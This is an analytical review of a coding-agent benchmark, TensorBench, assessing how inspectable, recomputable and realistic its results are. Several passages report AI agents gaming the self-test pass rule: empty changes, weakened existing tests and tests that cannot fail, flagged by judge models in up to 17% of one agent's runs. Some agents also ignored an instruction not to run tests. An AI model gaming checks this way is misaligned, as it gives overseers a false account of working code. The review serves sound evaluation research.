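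The order of the steps can save an assessor a lot of work, because if the claim fails early, the assessor can stop before rerunning the evaluation. The claim comes first because it determines which properties matter. The released parts come next, especially the rule for what counts as a pass, since nobody can interpret a recomputed score without it. The assessor should then recompute the totals, redo the grading and rerun the evaluation, in that order, because each step takes more resources than the last. Realism comes last because it usually requires evidence from outside the release.

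The verdicts below rest on the TensorBench paper's description of its files, so a test of the files themselves could change them.

### The claim

In each feature task, the agent has to write the feature and tests for it. The harness applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of Scorch and runs all the existing tests and the agent's own. The agent passes if no test fails.

The developers claim only that, on 64.8% of tasks, Opus 4.7 left Scorch passing all the tests. They warn that this isn't the share of tasks it completed correctly. Readers will be tempted to draw broader conclusions, for example that Opus 4.7 can build 65% of requested features, or that it is a better programmer than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which passed about 59%.

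### Inspectability: good files, odd pass rule

The release covers all the main parts, including the task descriptions, the harness and grading code, and the agents' changes and logs. The paper prints the prompt template and the commands that started each agent. It also identifies the environment image by digest, which none of the eight agent benchmarks in the five-field disclosure audit did. The coding products add their own instructions to the prompt, so the models receive more than the template. The release has no reference solutions, so readers can't compare an agent's code with a correct version.

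This openness lets readers see a serious weakness in the pass rule. An agent that changed nothing would pass every task where Scorch's existing tests pass at the start, because it would add no tests that could fail. It could score close to 100%, far above Opus 4.7. The release includes test results from before each change, so readers can calculate this score exactly.

The rule also penalises thorough testing. In one task, Opus 4.7 wrote 53 tests for its new feature and 52 passed. The attempt failed because the other test caught a real bug, in which the code converted 64-bit numbers to 32-bit ones. Without that test, the same code would have passed.

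The paper also reports how often each agent broke an existing test. Readers can use this to estimate what the agents would have scored if they had submitted the same code without any tests of their own.

| Agent | All tests pass | Existing tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 59% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 39% | 63.3% |
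| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 36% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 54.8% |

Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 22 points to 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex overtakes GPT-5.4. The differences between the two columns show how much the published scores depend on the tests each agent chose to write, though neither column shows how many features work.

The developers had two judge models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, check all 1,393 runs for abuse of the rule, such as empty changes, weakened existing tests, and new tests that couldn't fail or didn't use the requested feature. The judges flagged a substantive pattern of such behaviour in at most 1.5% of judged runs for five agents, 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.0% for Qwen3-Coder.

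These rates leave out 220 runs on which the judges disagreed, including 87 of Gemini's 199 runs, so Gemini's true rate could be quite different. To prevent self-preference, GPT-5.5 alone judged Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 alone judged GPT-5.5. This is sensible, but it makes the two agents hard to compare. The audit flagged 13.1% of Opus 4.7's runs and none of GPT-5.5's for tests that didn't use the requested feature, a difference that could partly reflect GPT-5.5 being the stricter judge.

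### Recomputation: saved patches are the most useful part

The release has a result file for every agent and task, so a reader can redo the totals. A script regrades the saved test output without rerunning the tests. The success rule, as the paper describes it, requires zero failures and zero errors but doesn't require that any test ran. A run that crashed before any test started could therefore count as a pass, unless the code guards against this. A reader can check by searching the saved output for passes with no completed tests.

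The saved patches allow a much stronger check, because an outsider can apply them to Scorch and run new tests that the agents never saw, without the original models. The developers suggest hidden tests for a representative subset of tasks. If someone wrote such tests for a random 50 of Opus 4.7's 129 passes and 35 of the patches passed, the estimated share of sound passes would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. They should sample some failures too, because an agent's own test can wrongly reject correct code. The published pass rates therefore aren't strict upper bounds on correct work, although the developers describe them that way for Gemini and Qwen3-Coder.

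A full rerun would be less exact. The paper gives the run dates but not dated model versions, and some of the coding products were updated during the runs. The section on resource budgets gives a two-hour limit but no limits on memory or processing power.

The developers spent about $650 on the audit, or roughly $0.23 for each of some 2,800 calls to the judges. This doesn't indicate what a rerun would cost, because agents would work on 1,393 tasks for up to two hours each. With 125 containers in parallel, as in the original, the rerun could take up to 22 hours.

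Repeat runs are needed mainly to settle the order of the top two agents, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each ran once per task, and chance alone gives the gap between two single-run scores a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points. The two agents are only about 6 points apart. By the run-to-run formula, six runs of each should be enough to detect a real difference of that size. The 22-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 is about 4.5 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

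Repeated runs would also help explain why the top two agents passed such different tasks. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05. The developers conclude that agents pass different subsets of the tasks. But if two runs of Opus 4.7 agreed just as poorly, the low kappa would mostly reflect random variation between runs, including in which tests the agent happened to write.

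### Realism: real tools, invented requests

The agents worked in real coding products on a real codebase, which is the most realistic part of the test. However, *Fast Autoscheduling for Sparse ML Frameworks* (Yan, Root and colleagues, 2026) describes the codebase, Scorch, as a prototype. Results on it may not carry over to a mature project with many users, or to software unrelated to compilers.

A language model, not users, came up with all 194 feature tasks after exploring the code, and the developers inspected the descriptions. The descriptions often name the exact files and functions to change, which a user's request might not do. Some tasks overlap, with two on padding sparse tensors and two on a "ragged" storage format, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

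The descriptions also tell agents not to run the test suite, although programmers normally run it before submitting code. The harness didn't enforce this instruction, and Opus 4.7 ran tests in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. The developers found little relationship between running tests and passing, but agents that ignored the instruction worked under different conditions from those that followed it.

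The grader is the least realistic part, because a programmer who misunderstands a request can write code and tests that share the mistake. Other benchmarks have compared agents' own tests with hidden ones:

- In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents extend the same code in stages, only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Among attempts at the same task and stage, those with passing self-tests did only 5 points better than those with failing ones.
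- *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for agents in a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Of the runs that passed a self-test, 25–34% did so with a faulty patch.
- In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. Their tests accepted a correct human solution in only 30–56% of cases and rejected 13–84% of wrong ones. The second range is imprecise, since it comes from only 7 to 20 code repositories per model.

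Multiplying TensorBench's scores by any of these figures would be wrong. In most of its successful Opus 4.7 runs, the agent never ran the tests, so it couldn't adjust them to match what its code did. A pass may therefore mean more than it does in *FeatureArc*. The same agent also wrote both the code and the tests, so they are less likely to disagree about names than in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. But all three sources give good reason to expect that many of the 129 passes contain faults.

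Passing even independent tests doesn't establish that code is usable. In METR's review, maintainers would have merged only about half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed. The result was similar when METR counted any patch that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to final details don't explain the gap. TensorBench has a weaker grader than SWE-bench Verified and no review by maintainers.

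### Three verdicts instead of one

| Property | Verdict | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | High | Fairly high | Missing or incomplete files |
| Recomputation | High for totals and grading, partial for reruns | Moderate | An attempt to regrade the patches or repeat the runs |
| Realism | Low as evidence of usable code, despite realistic tools | Moderate | Hidden tests and maintainers' reviews of the saved patches |

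Turning these verdicts into numbers and averaging them can hide differences between releases, even if it makes dozens of them easier to compare. A release that scores 1 for inspectability, 1 for recomputation and 0 for realism has an average of about 0.67, and so does one that scores 0.67 on all three.

One release might be a public multiple-choice quiz with every answer saved, and another might use fairly realistic office tasks and publish half of them, with partial logs. A researcher checking a disputed ranking would learn more from the first release, because readers can verify that model A beat model B on the quiz. But the quiz result is almost no evidence of how either model would do at work. The second release gives some evidence about that, so it would be more useful to a buyer choosing an office assistant, even though nobody can fully verify its scores.

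TensorBench could get the same average, with 1 for inspectability, 0.67 for recomputation and 0.33 for realism. Different weights would separate the three releases, but the right weights depend on the claim. An average also lets a strength offset a weakness it can't fix. For example, publishing TensorBench's missing memory and processing limits would make a rerun easier and raise its average, but it wouldn't make the patches more usable.

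Someone sorting many releases can set a minimum for each property the claim requires and reject any release that falls below one. TensorBench fails on realism for a claim about usable code, however open it is, but realism doesn't matter for a claim about its own published totals.

### Which uses the scores support

The release supports comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, as they performed in April 2026 under TensorBench's own pass rule. Opus 4.7 also did better on the existing tests alone, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on the tests it wrote.

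The release is also good evidence about how often these agents break working code in Scorch. Opus 4.7 broke at least one existing test in 16.1% of tasks, compared with 27.1% for Opus 4.6. The agents didn't write those tests, so this figure avoids the main weakness of the headline score. It should still appear next to a measure of how much the agent built, because an agent could avoid breaking tests by doing nothing. Researchers can also use the saved patches to study how agents fail or to try out better graders.

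Other uses need more evidence:

- To rank Opus 4.7 above GPT-5.5, testers need repeated runs. Even then the result would compare Claude Code with Codex as complete products, since each model ran in its own company's harness.
- To estimate how many features the agents built correctly, someone has to write hidden tests.
- To predict how much of the code a team would accept, maintainers have to review it.
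- To apply the scores to other software, testers need tasks from other projects, preferably ones that users requested.
- To trust scores from newer models, testers need fresh tasks or a check for contamination. The original runs took place before the release, but later models could have trained on the public tasks and on the patches that passed.
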